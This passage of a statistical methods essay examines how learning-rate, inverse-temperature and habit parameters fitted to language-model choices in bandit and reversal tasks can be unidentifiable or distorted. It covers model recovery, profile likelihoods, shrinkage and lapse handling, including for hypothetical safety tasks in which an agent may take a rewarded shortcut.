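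| Agent and schedule | Chosen-only: α+ | α− | β | Both-options: α+ | α− | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed | 0.421 | 0.026 | 3.342 | 0.469 | 0.017 | 2.458 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, random | 0.143 | 0.030 | 7.519 | 0.521 | 0.020 | 2.502 | 0.400 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, fixed | 0.250 | 0.260 | 7.421 | 0.369 | 0.139 | 4.711 | 0.848 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, random | 0.252 | 0.259 | 8.456 | 0.381 | 0.154 | 5.556 | 0.714 |
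| GPT-5.2, fixed | 0.202 | 0.117 | 5.876 | 0.262 | 0.083 | 3.349 | 0.884 |
| GPT-5.2, random | 0.182 | 0.112 | 7.017 | 0.257 | 0.088 | 3.752 | 0.817 |
| People | 0.935 | 0.755 | 1.326 | 0.975 | 0.498 | 1.296 | 0.404 |

Gemini's results are the most worrying for claims about penalties. Under the chosen-only model and the fixed schedule, its fitted learning rates for gains and losses are nearly equal (0.250 and 0.260). Under the both-options model, its rate for gains is more than twice its rate for losses (0.369 and 0.139), even though both models were fitted to the same choices. In the both-options model, a loss also raises the other planet's estimated value, so a smaller α− produces the same amount of switching. β is lower in this model, so α+ must be larger to reproduce how reliably Gemini stayed after a win.

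The two accounts do sometimes make different predictions. After a loss on the first trial, which starts with both estimates at 0, the chosen-only values imply that Gemini switches 87% of the time, while the both-options values imply 77%. With 200 runs per schedule, the opening trials alone could be a useful test of the two accounts.

The inverse temperature, β, is just as unstable. GPT-5.2's β falls from 5.876 to 3.349 when the learning model can also update the unchosen planet's estimate. Under the chosen-only model, DeepSeek's β more than doubles from the fixed to the random schedule (3.342 to 7.519). This looks like a much stronger commitment to the favored planet when the order is unpredictable, but under the both-options model β hardly changes (2.458 to 2.502). DeepSeek's α+ also drops by two-thirds between schedules in the chosen-only fit, so α and β may be trading off against each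 other. For Gemini and GPT-5.2, β rises by 12% to 19% under either learning model, so the schedule's effect is at least consistent for those two.

Wang and colleagues warn against taking these numbers too literally. They write that inverse temperature can become "a catch-all for missing structure", and that apparent determinism may come from a habit of repeating choices regardless of their value. They add that very high learning rates in such a task may mean that the agent has noticed a change of state, which neither model represents.

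Both models also lack a perseveration term, which weakens even the result that looks most secure, that DeepSeek ignores losses. Its α− is close to zero in all four fits, but all four omit this term. An agent with β = 0 and φ = 3.3 would repeat 96.5% of its choices after both wins and losses, which is consistent with DeepSeek's behavior after each. That agent might not match the rest of DeepSeek's record, but checking would require fitting a model that includes habit.

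The distinction matters in practice because Wang and colleagues suggest a different remedy for each mechanism, though neither remedy targets habit. For an agent that makes little use of losses, they propose prompts or training that force it to explain what a loss implies. For an agent that has dismissed the alternative, they propose having it explicitly evaluate the unchosen option on every trial.

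### Writing down the rivals

The way to avoid these problems is to decide on the rival models before looking at the fits, and to include every process that could plausibly produce the behavior in question. For the shortcut task, a reasonable full model would be:

probability of the shortcut = (1 − ε) / (1 + e^(−L)) + ε/2

L = β(Q_shortcut − Q_approved) + φ(C_shortcut − C_approved) − c

Here ε is the lapse rate, the share of trials on which the agent chooses at random. The constant c, added for safety tasks, represents a steady preference for the approved action because the instructions require it. Without c, an agent that obeys the rule even after a rewarded shortcut would probably look like one with a low α+. The estimates can use one learning rate or two, with or without an update for the unchosen action. Fixing some of the parameters, for instance φ = 0 or α+ = α−, gives simpler models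 for comparison. For a task with reversals, the comparison should also include a model in which the agent tries to infer which state it is in.

Abels and colleagues followed much of this approach for social dilemmas, adding a lapse rate to their repetition term. They also gave each agent 100 of their 500 scenarios ten times, because differences between answers to the same scenario help estimate the lapse rate and β.

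### Comparing them on new choices

A model with more parameters nearly always fits the original data better, so the comparison should use choices that played no part in the fitting. Abels and colleagues did this and found that their full model predicted held-out choices better than constrained versions did. With language models it makes sense to hold out whole runs. Choices within a run depend on each other, and new runs cost little. BIC and similar scores are a cheaper substitute. (Wang and colleagues name one of these, the deviance information criterion, as their method for comparing the two reversal models, but they report no scores.)

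Held-out prediction does little to separate learning models when agents rarely switch. For an agent that repeats 96.5% of its choices, a model that doesn't use outcomes and always assigns a repeat a probability of 0.965 has an average log loss of 0.15 per choice, against 0.69 for a coin flip. Any sensible candidate will score about as well, so the differences that matter for a claim about penalties come from a handful of switches in each run. It helps to report scores for the trials after a loss separately.

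Xie's simulations give a more general reason not to assume that the model that best predicts choices will also best predict the effect of a penalty. Even when the simulated agents chose by learned reward values, a Llama model trained without reward information predicted their choices with an average error of 0.475, not far above the 0.392 of a Llama model trained with it. In some conditions, neural networks predicted choices better than a simple reinforcement learning model but were less accurate about how the agents would respond to different rewards.

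### Simulating from the winner

The next step is to simulate the winning model on the task, using its fitted parameters, and compare its behavior with the language model's. This is a harder test than predicting one choice at a time, because the simulation continues from its own earlier choices instead of the language model's real history.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) evaluates a language model called Centaur as a stand-in for human participants. On a reversal task, it compares Centaur with other models, including one that only repeats the previous choice. This simple model predicts choices reasonably well. But when it generates its own choices, it picks an option at random and keeps choosing it with a fixed probability, so a reversal has no effect on it.

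The statistics to compare are how often the agent stays after a win, how often it switches after a loss, and how many trials it keeps choosing the old option after a reversal. The overall share of good choices is less useful, because a model without a habit term can match it while predicting too little staying after wins and too much switching after losses.

The simulation must use the same definitions as the analysis of the real runs. In Wang and colleagues' task, for example, no state lasts longer than 16 trials, yet DeepSeek's average perseveration after a switch was 19.6 trials under the fixed schedule and 27.4 under the random one. The count must therefore have continued into later states, where the old choice may have been correct again. Under this definition, a simulated agent with a modest habit of repeating choices could produce similarly long streaks and look far less flexible than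 it is.

### Checking that the right model can win

All of this assumes that the comparison would pick the right model if it were among the candidates. Model recovery tests this assumption by simulating runs from each candidate, fitting all the candidates to each simulated dataset, and counting how often the comparison picks the model that generated the data. The simulated runs should have the same length, rewards and number of reversals as the real ones, and their parameters should produce similar rates of staying and switching. Model recovery does not test whether the fit returns the correct parameter values.

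Sugawara and Katahira ran this check on their three models. They generated data from five versions of the models under two kinds of feedback and recovered the true model in nine of the ten cases. The exception was a hybrid agent with both a habit and a bias toward confirming outcomes, which also saw the results of the option it had not chosen. Many language models may well be agents of this kind, and several of the published tasks show them both outcomes.

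Model recovery requires no calls to a language model, so there is little reason to leave it until after the data are in. If it shows that habit and weak learning from losses cannot be distinguished in a planned shortcut task, the designer can still add reversals or lengthen the runs. If the data already exist, the researcher can only make claims that hold under every model that has not been ruled out. For Gemini in the reversal task, the researcher could not then say that it learns less from losses than from gains. The researcher could still say that Gemini switched after about a quarter of its losses while people switched after half of theirs, because that claim requires no learning model.

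## Checking whether the parameters can be told apart

Even with the right equations, quite different parameter values can predict almost the same choices. This is called an identifiability problem, and fitting software returns a best value despite it. Sometimes no amount of data could separate two sets of values. More often, enough data could separate them, but a run of 100 choices contains too few choices where their predictions differ.

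### Fast learning or consistent choice

Suppose an agent starts with both estimates at 0, takes the shortcut and gets a reward of 1. The shortcut's estimate rises to α, so if φ = 0, the log-odds of taking it again are αβ. An agent with α = 0.1 and β = 10 and an agent with α = 0.5 and β = 2 both have log-odds of 1, so each repeats the shortcut with probability 0.731. The second agent learns five times as fast as the first, but the next choice can't distinguish them.

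Longer histories help because the estimate after n rewards in a row is 1 − (1 − α)^n, which is not proportional to α when n > 1.

| Two agents with the same αβ | Chance of a repeat after one reward | After ten rewards in a row | Choices needed to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.5, β = 2 | 0.731 for both | 0.9985 and 0.881 | about 16 |
| α = 0.2, β = 5 and α = 0.25, β = 4 | 0.731 for both | 0.989 and 0.978 | about 570 |
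| α = 0.01, β = 50 and α = 0.02, β = 25 | 0.622 for both | 0.992 and 0.990 | about 10,000 |

The last column gives the number of choices needed for the first agent's parameter values to fit better than the second's by an average of 1.92 in log-likelihood, the conventional margin for ruling out a value of one parameter at 95% confidence. It assumes that the first agent in each pair made the choices, all of them after ten rewards in a row. The third pair is the most troubling because one learning rate is double the other, yet no published run comes close to the length needed to detect the difference.

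*Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* gives the general rule for a model in which the estimate of an unchosen action also decays. A reward immediately adds αβ to the action's score, and this effect is multiplied by 1 − α on every later trial. In the simpler model used here, the effect fades only when the agent tries the same action again. Choices therefore reflect both the size of the initial jump and how fast it fades. Only the fading identifies α, and dividing the jump by α then gives β. When α is small, the effect of a reward hardly fades within a run, so the choices determine the product αβ and little else.

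This trade-off probably explains much of the odd behavior of DeepSeek's β in the reversal task. Under the chosen-only model, β more than doubled between the two schedules while α+ fell, but their product changed only from about 1.41 to 1.08. Wang and colleagues note that either a larger β or faster growth of the estimates after wins can produce the same high rate of staying. In their both-options model, the jump after a first win is α+β(1 + κ), which for DeepSeek is about 1.78 under one schedule and 1.82 under the other. A claim about how far one win shifts DeepSeek's next choice would be safer than a claim about its learning rate or determinism.

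Some researchers avoid the problem by fixing one of the parameters. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* used a task with fully predictable feedback, where the learning rate α and the softmax temperature could not be estimated separately. The researchers set α to 0.06 for everyone, then repeated the analysis with six values between 0.01 and 0.20 to check that the choice did not matter. This was reasonable because they were studying how strongly people acted on values they had already learned. It would not work for testing whether an agent learns slowly from penalties, because that requires estimating the learning rate.

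### Response times and what could replace them

Because of the trade-off, even ordinary studies of people need many more participants. In *Joint modeling of reaction times and choice improves parameter identifiability*, Ballard and McClure calculated how many a researcher needs for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between learning rate and another variable. A standard power calculation gives about 85 people, but the noise from fitting raises that by 60%, to about 136.

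Ballard and McClure's remedy was to fit response times together with choices. People tend to answer faster when one option looks clearly better, so response times contain information about the size of the value difference even when the choice was never in doubt. With a learning rate (α) of 0.5, the estimate for an action that always pays 1 is within about 3% of its limit after five rewards, and response times should level off about then. With α = 0.1, they should keep shortening for twenty trials or more. In both simulations and real data, adding response times substantially improved the recovery of learning rates. Adding prior assumptions about plausible parameter values helped further in simulation, but interfered with the benefit of response times in the real data, where those assumptions may have been wrong.

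In *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning*, Bera, Fengler and colleagues (2026) found that leaving out response times can bias parameter estimates as well as make them less precise. They modeled how people use short-term memory and slow reward learning to learn which of three responses goes with each picture. Models fitted to choices alone overestimated the learning rate for slow reward learning and then predicted too many correct answers in a later test. The model that included response times predicted the test results well. Its estimates also showed slower reward learning in people with schizophrenia, a difference that did not appear in the choice-only models.

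Language models have no response time in this sense, since the delay before an answer depends partly on the server. The nearest equivalent is the number of tokens a model generates while reasoning. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites work in which the correlation between this number and average human response times ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 across seven kinds of reasoning task. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found weaker correlations, from 0.20 to 0.55, on 160 items that required choosing which of two explanations better fitted a short story.

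These correlations concern puzzle difficulty. They don't establish that a model reasons longer when two actions in a learning task have similar estimated values, which the method would need. The counts are also noisy. For GPT-OSS-20B, Arthur had to average 19 runs of the same items before the correlation stabilized. An agent that answers with a single letter generates no reasoning to count.

With a language model, unlike with a person, a researcher can freeze the conversation at a chosen point and sample the next answer as many times as needed to measure the choice probability directly. If the agent answers with one token and the provider reveals the token probabilities, a single query is enough. In a reinforcement learning model without habit, the log-odds are αβ after one reward and αβ(2 − α) after two. The ratio of the second to the first is 2 − α, which is 1.9 for the agent with α = 0.1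 and 1.5 for the agent with α = 0.5. If the equations hold, measuring the probability after each reward would therefore separate these agents, which are indistinguishable after one reward. Gumaan read probabilities in a similar way for failed tool calls, but the bandit and reversal studies fitted only the sampled choices.

### The unit of reward

The value estimates are linear in reward. If every reward is multiplied by c, an estimate that starts at 0 is also c times as large on every trial:

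cQ + α(cr − cQ) = c[Q + α(r − Q)]

Dividing β by c then leaves βQ and every predicted choice unchanged, with the same α and φ. No experiment can distinguish the two versions, so a value of β can be interpreted only if we know how the rewards were coded.

This makes comparisons between studies treacherous. Before fitting the reversal data, Wang and colleagues rescaled wins and losses to +1 and −1, which gave Gemini a β of 7.421 under the fixed schedule. In a study that codes a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the two outcomes are only half as far apart, so the same sensitivity would appear as a β of about 14.8. (The conversion isn't exact on early trials. A starting estimate of 0 lies midway between win and loss in the first coding and equals a loss in the second.)

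A harder version of the problem arises within a single study, because two agents may give different weight to the same reward. In *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, van Maanen and Miletić (2020) write this weight as a separate parameter and show that choices cannot separate it from β. The usual model avoids this by fixing the weight at 1 for everyone. The learning rate can be identified whichever of the two is fixed.

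They also use a simpler model, of how people detect faint signals, to show how such an assumption can change a conclusion. They simulated 20 participants whose criterion for reporting a signal depended on an outside factor. When the analysis made the standard assumption that perceptual noise is equal for everyone, it correctly linked the factor to the criterion. When it instead assumed that signal strength is equal for everyone, the factor seemed to be linked mainly to noise. A researcher could misread a link between low β and unsafe behavior across language models in the same way.

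### Choices that are almost always the same

β is also hard to estimate when an agent nearly always does the same thing. Suppose an agent makes 100 choices, and each time it picks the better action, whose estimate is 0.5 higher. The log-likelihood is −0.67 at β = 10, −0.005 at β = 20 and practically 0 at β = 40. A larger β always fits better, but by less and less. By the 1.92 criterion, these choices rule out values of β below about 8 but set no upper limit.

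If the agent picks the worse action once, the best-fitting β drops from infinity to 9.2, and a second such choice lowers it to 7.8. A single choice can therefore determine whether an agent's fitted β is moderate or enormous.

The perseveration weight φ also can't be estimated precisely for an agent that never switches. If action values have no influence, 99 repeats in a row fit any φ above about 3.9. The learning rate α can also stop affecting choices. Once one action has earned a reward and the other has earned nothing, any α above 0 gives the rewarded action a higher value, and a very large β makes the agent almost certain to choose it, however small the difference.

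Researchers usually respond by limiting the range the software searches. Nunes and Rudiuk (2018), in *The Importance of Constraint Smoothness for Parameter Estimation in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, tested such limits on 8,640 simulated agents with learning rates between 0.2 and 0.8. The software could search from 0 to 1, and many estimates ended up exactly at 0 or 1 even though no true value was near either limit. This happened less in longer runs but still occurred at 200 trials. Average accuracy fell only slightly, but agents with different true values got the same estimate, which damaged their ordering. Gentle penalties on extreme values preserved the order better, although the test favored them somewhat because the penalties covered the range from which the true values came.

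Reporting β as a predicted choice probability also helps, because values that the choices can't separate then look nearly identical. *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026), an economics paper whose α is unrelated to learning, fitted a model to 200 choices from each of 52 people. One parameter could grow without limit, so the paper replaced it with the accuracy it implied at the highest reward, which ranges from 0.5 to 1. For β, the equivalent would be the predicted chance of taking the better action when its estimated value is 0.5 higher than the other's. That chance is 0.993 at β = 10 and above 0.9999 at β = 20.

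### Profile likelihoods

All these problems show up in a profile likelihood. The researcher fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits the others each time, and records how far the log-likelihood falls below its maximum. A sharp peak means the data determine the parameter, and a plateau means they don't.

For example, a researcher freezes two conversations. In one, the agent has taken the shortcut once and received a reward of 1. In the other, it has done so ten times in a row. The researcher samples the next choice 100 times from the first and 50 times from the second, and the agent repeats the shortcut 73 times and 49 times. Assuming no habit, the profile for α looks like this:

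| α fixed at | Best β | Predicted repeats after one reward | After ten rewards | Fall in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 16.8 | 66% | 99.6% | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 7.8 | 69% | 99.4% | 1.0 |
| 0.24 | 4.2 | 73% | 98% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2.6 | 78% | 93% | 2.2 |

The best-fitting value of α is 0.24, but every value from about 0.04 to 0.48 has a log-likelihood within 1.92 of the maximum. An agent that barely learns and an agent that moves almost halfway to each new outcome therefore both fit the data acceptably. The other parameters have to be refitted at each value of α, because fixing β at 4.2 and varying only α would give a much narrower range and make the estimate look more precise than it is.

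Letting φ vary makes the parameters even harder to tell apart. Both α = 0.1, β = 5.3, φ = 0.47 and α = 0.5, β = 5.8, φ = −1.9 now reproduce the two percentages exactly. The profile is completely flat because the model has three parameters and the data are only two percentages. More samples from the same two conversations would not help. The researcher could instead add a third conversation in which the agent took the shortcut once and got 0. If the estimates start at 0, they are still equal after that outcome, so any tendency to repeat the shortcut must come from φ or from a steady preference for the shortcut. The researcher can check for such a preference by running the same history with the other action.

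Researchers can draw the same curves for ordinary runs. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) plots them for one simulated participant making 300 judgments of visual contrast. When the choices contained little noise, the curves bent enough to show a peak near the true values. When the likelihood was approximated from only a few random samples, the curve became jagged and its peak was hard to find, so a jagged curve may only mean that the approximation needs more samples.

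### Posterior correlations

Bayesian fitting returns many plausible combinations of parameter values, known as the posterior, instead of a single best one. If α and β trade off, high values of one go with low values of the other. In the example without habit, the acceptable pairs run from α = 0.04 with β = 16.8 to α = 0.48 with β = 2.6. The learning rate varies twelvefold, while the product αβ varies less than twofold. Published tables usually give only a mean and a standard deviation for each parameter, which aren't enough to reconstruct the correlation.

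The correlation has to be computed from the posterior of one agent or group. Sugawara and Katahira were worried that φ and β might trade off in their gradual-habit models, so they compared the two estimates across people and found no significant correlation. That is reassuring, but estimates can be uncorrelated across people even when the parameters trade off within each person's data. A correlation across people could also arise because those who choose consistently really do repeat themselves more. Sugawara and Katahira also ran a recovery test, which checks more directly whether the parameters can be told apart.

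Another useful check is to compare a parameter's posterior with its prior, the range of values assumed before seeing the data. *Efficient Bayesian inference of fully stochastic epidemiological models with applications to COVID-19* treats a parameter as weakly identifiable if the two are close, because the estimate then comes mostly from the prior.

A parameter's posterior can be narrow even when the model is wrong. In the reversal task under the random schedule, Gemini's group-level β had a posterior standard deviation of only 0.041, but the estimate of β fell by about 70 times that amount when the model allowed updates for the unchosen planet.

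### The bandit study and its ceiling of 5

These checks are useful for Wang and colleagues' earlier bandit study with Planets X and Y, which tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 and used a learning model without φ. The group estimates of β were near 4.998, just under the limit of 5, and the learning rates were low. Wang and colleagues interpret the high β as true determinism, but allow that a missing process might be responsible.

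A β estimate of 4.998 under a limit of 5 mostly reflects the limit. It would still pass the comparison with the prior, because the posterior is concentrated near 5 while the prior is spread evenly between 0 and 5. The intraclass correlation for β, which measures how well repeated measurement preserves differences, was near 0. This would be expected if the limit had pushed every run to the same value, so it isn't evidence that the runs or the language models were equally deterministic.

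A β of 5 can be tested by calculating how often it predicts the agent will stay with the same planet. In one condition, both planets gave a reward 25% of the time. The study's reward totals, up to about 74 per 100 trials in the other condition, suggest that a win counted as 1 and a failure as 0. If the fit used the same coding, the estimate for a planet the agent keeps visiting settles around 0.25, while the estimate for a planet it has never visited stays at 0. The log-odds of staying are then 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, so the predicted probability of staying is 78%.

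No learning rate raises the average probability of staying much above that. A higher α makes the estimate swing more widely around 0.25, but the choice curve flattens at the top, so upswings raise the probability of staying less than downswings lower it. Visits to the other planet raise that planet's estimate above 0, which usually narrows the gap between the two estimates. After a loss, the predicted probability of staying is at most 78%.

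Under strict decoding, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after 3% of losses, but the fitted model predicts switching after at least 22%. In a run with 75 losses, that is about 17 predicted switches, compared with the two or three the agents made.

Other reward codings don't explain the fit. If failures counted as −1, the estimate for the visited planet would settle near −0.5, and the model would predict that the agent almost always leaves. If wins counted as 100, a β far below 5 would make choices nearly deterministic, so nothing would have pushed the estimates toward the limit.

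So either the limit was too low or the model lacked a process that makes the agent repeat its choices. Without φ, β must be at least 14 to keep switches after losses down to 3% with a value gap of 0.25. Such a β is plausible, given the values the same group later found in the reversal task, once converted to this coding. A φ of about 3.5 produces the same switch rate even if value has no influence, but that agent would stay with a planet that had never paid out, whereas the agent without φ stays because the planet has paid out.

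The low learning rates are no more reliable than the β estimates. If an agent ignores every outcome and never leaves its first planet, a model without φ again accounts for the repeats with a low α. A rough calculation with β held at 5 puts the best-fitting α for this agent at a little over 0.1. Pure habit would thus produce the pattern that the study reports, a low learning rate and a β at the ceiling, which a reader could easily mistake for slow learning and choices that closely follow learned values.

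The recorded choices could probably answer much of this question without new runs. When both planets give a reward 25% of the time, the first trip fails in about 150 of a condition's 200 runs. If the estimates start at 0, they are still equal after that failure, and a model without φ predicts that half of the agents in those runs will switch planets on the second trial, whatever its α and β. (If the estimates start above 0, it predicts that more than half will.) An agent with a φ of 3.5 would stay about 97% of the time. The comparison should include runs with the order of the planets reversed, since a preference for the first-listed planet could otherwise be mistaken for habit.

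## Estimating the parameters, one run at a time or as a group

When a run leaves many parameter values almost equally plausible, the estimation method determines which of them a study reports. Some methods use only data from that run, while others add an assumption about plausible values or use data from other runs. Psychologists combine data across people because the people they test are separate members of one population. When every run comes from the same language model, the population is less obvious.

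### Three ways to fit the same runs

Maximum likelihood, the method described so far, fits each run separately. It needs no assumptions beyond the learning model, and an ordinary computer can fit hundreds of runs quickly. *Dynamic noise estimation* chose it because it is simple and efficient, but acknowledged that hierarchical methods might have fitted better. The main weakness of maximum likelihood is noise, since an estimate from a short run can be far from the true value.

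Estimation with a fixed prior multiplies the likelihood by a prior chosen in advance and returns the parameter values that maximize the product, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. For the earlier agent, which picked the better action in all 100 choices, maximum likelihood gives no finite β. An exponential prior, which favors small values, gives an estimate of 11.0 if its mean is 5 and 13.8 if its mean is 20. The choices only rule out low values of β, so only the prior keeps these estimates finite, and neither is a measurement of β from the choices alone.

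If a prior comes from an earlier study, that study must also have defined the parameter the same way. In the gambling task, Li and colleagues fitted a model that multiplies each deck's old value by A on every round and adds the latest outcome if the player drew from that deck. They call A the learning rate, but a prior for A would be badly wrong for α, because a high A means slow forgetting and a high α means that new outcomes quickly replace old ones.

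Hierarchical Bayesian estimation estimates the prior from the data by fitting each run's parameters together with the mean and spread of the group they come from. In the bandit study by Wang and colleagues, each fit to 200 runs estimated a learning rate and an inverse temperature for every run, plus a group mean and spread for each parameter, for a total of 404 numbers. The software draws many plausible combinations of these numbers, which takes much longer than maximum likelihood. The researcher also has to check that the draws have settled on a stable distribution.

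The group's spread also needs a prior, and Wang and colleagues chose one that favors small values. Around a typical learning rate of 0.15, a spread equal to the prior's scale would put about two-thirds of runs between 0.11 and 0.20. The fit therefore started from the assumption that runs differ little. With 200 runs, the data can override that assumption, but only if individual runs contain enough information about the learning rate.

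### Shrinkage in numbers

Suppose that one run gives a learning rate of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.2. The group mean is 0.3, and the true rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. If all the distributions are bell-shaped, the weight on the run's own estimate is

w = 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2

and the pooled estimate is 0.3 + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.36. Statisticians call this pull toward the group mean shrinkage.

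Pooling lowers the average error because extreme estimates are usually extreme partly by luck. True rates in this group rarely exceed 0.5, so a noisy estimate of 0.6 probably comes from a run with a true rate of about 0.35 and a large upward error. Over many such runs, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.20 without pooling and 0.09 with it.

Reporting 0.3 for every run, without looking at any run's choices, would already give a typical error of 0.10. Using each run's own data only lowers that error to 0.09, so those data account for little of the improvement. The improvement is also an average, and estimates for unusual runs are less accurate. A run whose true rate is 0.6 will get an estimate of 0.36 on average.

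Shrinkage can also change the order of the runs. If a second run gives 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, its pooled estimate is 0.46, so it ranks above the run that gave 0.6. In a safety task, agents that rarely take the shortcut receive few penalties, so the pooled estimates of their α− will be near the group mean, however they actually respond to penalties.

### Correlating the estimates afterwards

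If all runs have the same standard error and the same group mean, pooling does not change how the per-run estimates correlate with a safety measure. Shrinkage moves every estimate the same proportion of the way to the mean, so the estimates look less noisy because they lie closer together, but they rank the runs no better. In the example, the estimates correlate with the true rates at only 0.45, with or without pooling, so a true correlation of 0.6 with a safety measure would appear as about 0.27.

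Pooling estimates within each of several groups can badly inflate a correlation. For example, three language models could have average learning rates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with 200 runs each. Within each model, the runs' true learning rates have a standard deviation of only 0.02, and each run's estimate has a standard error of 0.2. Each model has a single safety score, and the scores happen to rise in equal steps with the average learning rates. Across the 600 unpooled estimates, the correlation between learning rate and safety score is about 0.38. Shrinking each estimate toward its own model's mean raises the correlation to almost 1, because the estimates then barely vary within each model. There are still only three safety scores, and three scores unrelated to learning rate would fall in the same order as the learning rates, or the exact reverse, one time in three.

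The sounder approach is to include the relation with the safety measure in the hierarchical model itself, so that the result reflects the uncertainty about each parameter, and to add a separate level for language models. Joint models of two sessions can inflate correlations in a similar way. Wang and colleagues found that the learning rate was highly reliable, but they calculated their intraclass correlations from each run's average in the hierarchical fit. Each average depended partly on the other runs in its group, so the measurements they compared were not independent.

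### When two methods disagree

Even without pooling, parameter estimates can depend on the fitting method. *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models*, by Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, compared two ways of fitting the same learning models to ten datasets of people and animals performing bandit tasks. One was Nelder–Mead, the standard optimizer in the field, which keeps a small set of trial points and repeatedly replaces the worst of them. The other was a neural network trained to estimate the parameters. The two methods fitted the choices almost equally well but gave substantially different parameter values.

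Xiong and colleagues could not choose between the methods by quality of fit, so they compared them in other ways. According to an earlier version of the paper, the network's estimates lost less accuracy on new choices and held up better when the researchers perturbed them. They were also more consistent when the same subject repeated a task, and closer to the true values in simulations with limited data. The simulation results are the most persuasive, because a method can be consistent simply by giving everyone a similar value. These comparisons mean that a difference between two published learning rates may come from the fitting software. They don't show which method would be better for language models, whose choices are often much more repetitive than people's.

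One possible reason for such disagreements is that an optimizer can stop at a local peak. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* proves that the usual fitting problem is not convex, so a search that only climbs is not guaranteed to find the best values. The proposed method allows any pattern in which a reward's effect never grows, rather than requiring the effect to fade by the same proportion on every trial. This makes the problem convex, so any peak the software finds is the highest, and a further step can recover α and β. In simulated and real bandit tasks, the method performed about as well as the best existing ones and took much less time.

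A faster, more reliable search doesn't help when the peak is nearly flat. The published method would also need some changes to work with the simpler equations used here, in which unchosen actions keep their value.

Neural networks can also learn to estimate parameters entirely from simulated agents. *Comparing likelihood-based and likelihood-free approaches to fitting and comparing models* found that such networks matched hierarchical Bayesian estimates for choices between sooner and later rewards, and were much faster once trained. The range of simulated agents acts much like a prior, so a network trained on simulated people with moderate values of β would probably give moderate values for a language model too.

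### A few odd choices

Even one choice to which the learning model assigns almost no probability can lower the fitted inverse temperature β. In *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models*, Guo, Roelofs and Figner (2025) measured this effect with simulated agents that learned over 180 trials when to respond and when to hold back. They replaced a share of the choices with coin flips and refitted the model. The estimates of β worsened most, even when the share was small.

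Random choices also made differences in learning rate harder to detect. Guo and colleagues simulated pairs of groups with different average learning rates and counted how often a strict statistical test detected the difference. With maximum likelihood estimates, the test detected a medium-sized difference 93% of the time when the data were clean and 9% of the time when 5% of the choices were coin flips. About half of those coin flips would have matched the agent's choice anyway, so two or three contradictory choices in every hundred were enough to cause the drop.

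Adding a lapse rate to the model raised the 9% to 48%. This version recovered the share of random choices accurately (an average estimate of 5.3% when the truth was 5%) but did less well with β, perhaps because either a lower β or a higher lapse rate can explain an odd choice. A different remedy is to change the penalty for a badly predicted choice. If the model gave the actual choice a probability p, the usual penalty is −log p, which has no upper limit. One alternative is

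penalty = (1 − p^q) / q

With q = 0.2, a choice with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.65 to the loss, close to the usual 0.69. A choice with a probability of 0.00005 adds 4.3 instead of 9.9, and no choice can add more than 5.

Guo and colleagues recommend penalties of this kind for fits that treat each individual separately, but no method was best on every measure in their results. This penalty recovered the parameters best overall when 5% of choices were random, but it detected the medium-sized difference in learning rates only 29% of the time, less often than the lapse rate did. The method that detected that difference most often (71%) produced estimates of β almost unrelated to the true values, even with clean data.

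In a safety task, the unusual choices may be the important ones. If an agent takes the approved action 97 times and the shortcut three times, any of these methods could classify the shortcuts as lapses by a careful agent. A robust penalty may then improve the estimate of how the agent usually learns while discounting the only unsafe actions in the run. The researcher should count those actions separately and read the transcript around each one before treating it as noise.

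### What the group is

In the task with drifting rewards, Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of hierarchical model to 31 people and to 15 runs of each language model under each setting. The spread among the people describes real differences between individuals, but the 15 runs shared the same weights and instructions, so they could differ only in the tokens the software sampled and the rewards the agent saw. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that simulated characters produced by one language model are not independent, but that results from them can generalize to that language model under the same settings and similar prompts.

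If the learning equations were exactly right and the language model had one fixed set of parameters, the true spread in parameters between runs would be zero. Fitting one set of values to all the runs at once would then give the best estimate. A spread clearly above zero suggests that the equations omit something, most likely a process that gives early events in a run lasting effects.

In Wang and colleagues' bandit study, for example, when both planets were equally good and DeepSeek ran at a temperature of 1 with a narrow choice of tokens, Planet X's share of the choices averaged 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.45 across runs. The standard deviation would be 0.5 if half the runs chose only X and half only Y. Among people it was 0.18. A hierarchical model that drew each run's planet preference from a bell-shaped distribution would center that distribution on no preference, which describes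 hardly any of the runs. The same system produces both the runs that favor X and those that favor Y, because it tends to settle on a planet early and chance largely determines which.

Studies of people often aim to estimate each individual's parameters, whereas studies of a language model usually aim to estimate the average over runs. Variation between runs then matters mainly as a measure of how predictable the model is. A safety claim needs at least two further levels.

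| Level | What differs | What the variance describes | Usual number in published fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run, within a prompt wording | sampled tokens and outcomes | chance, and how strongly early events persist | 15 to 300 |
| Prompt wording, within a model version | phrasing, labels, order of options | sensitivity to irrelevant details | often one |
| Model version | the trained weights | differences between language models | about three to six |

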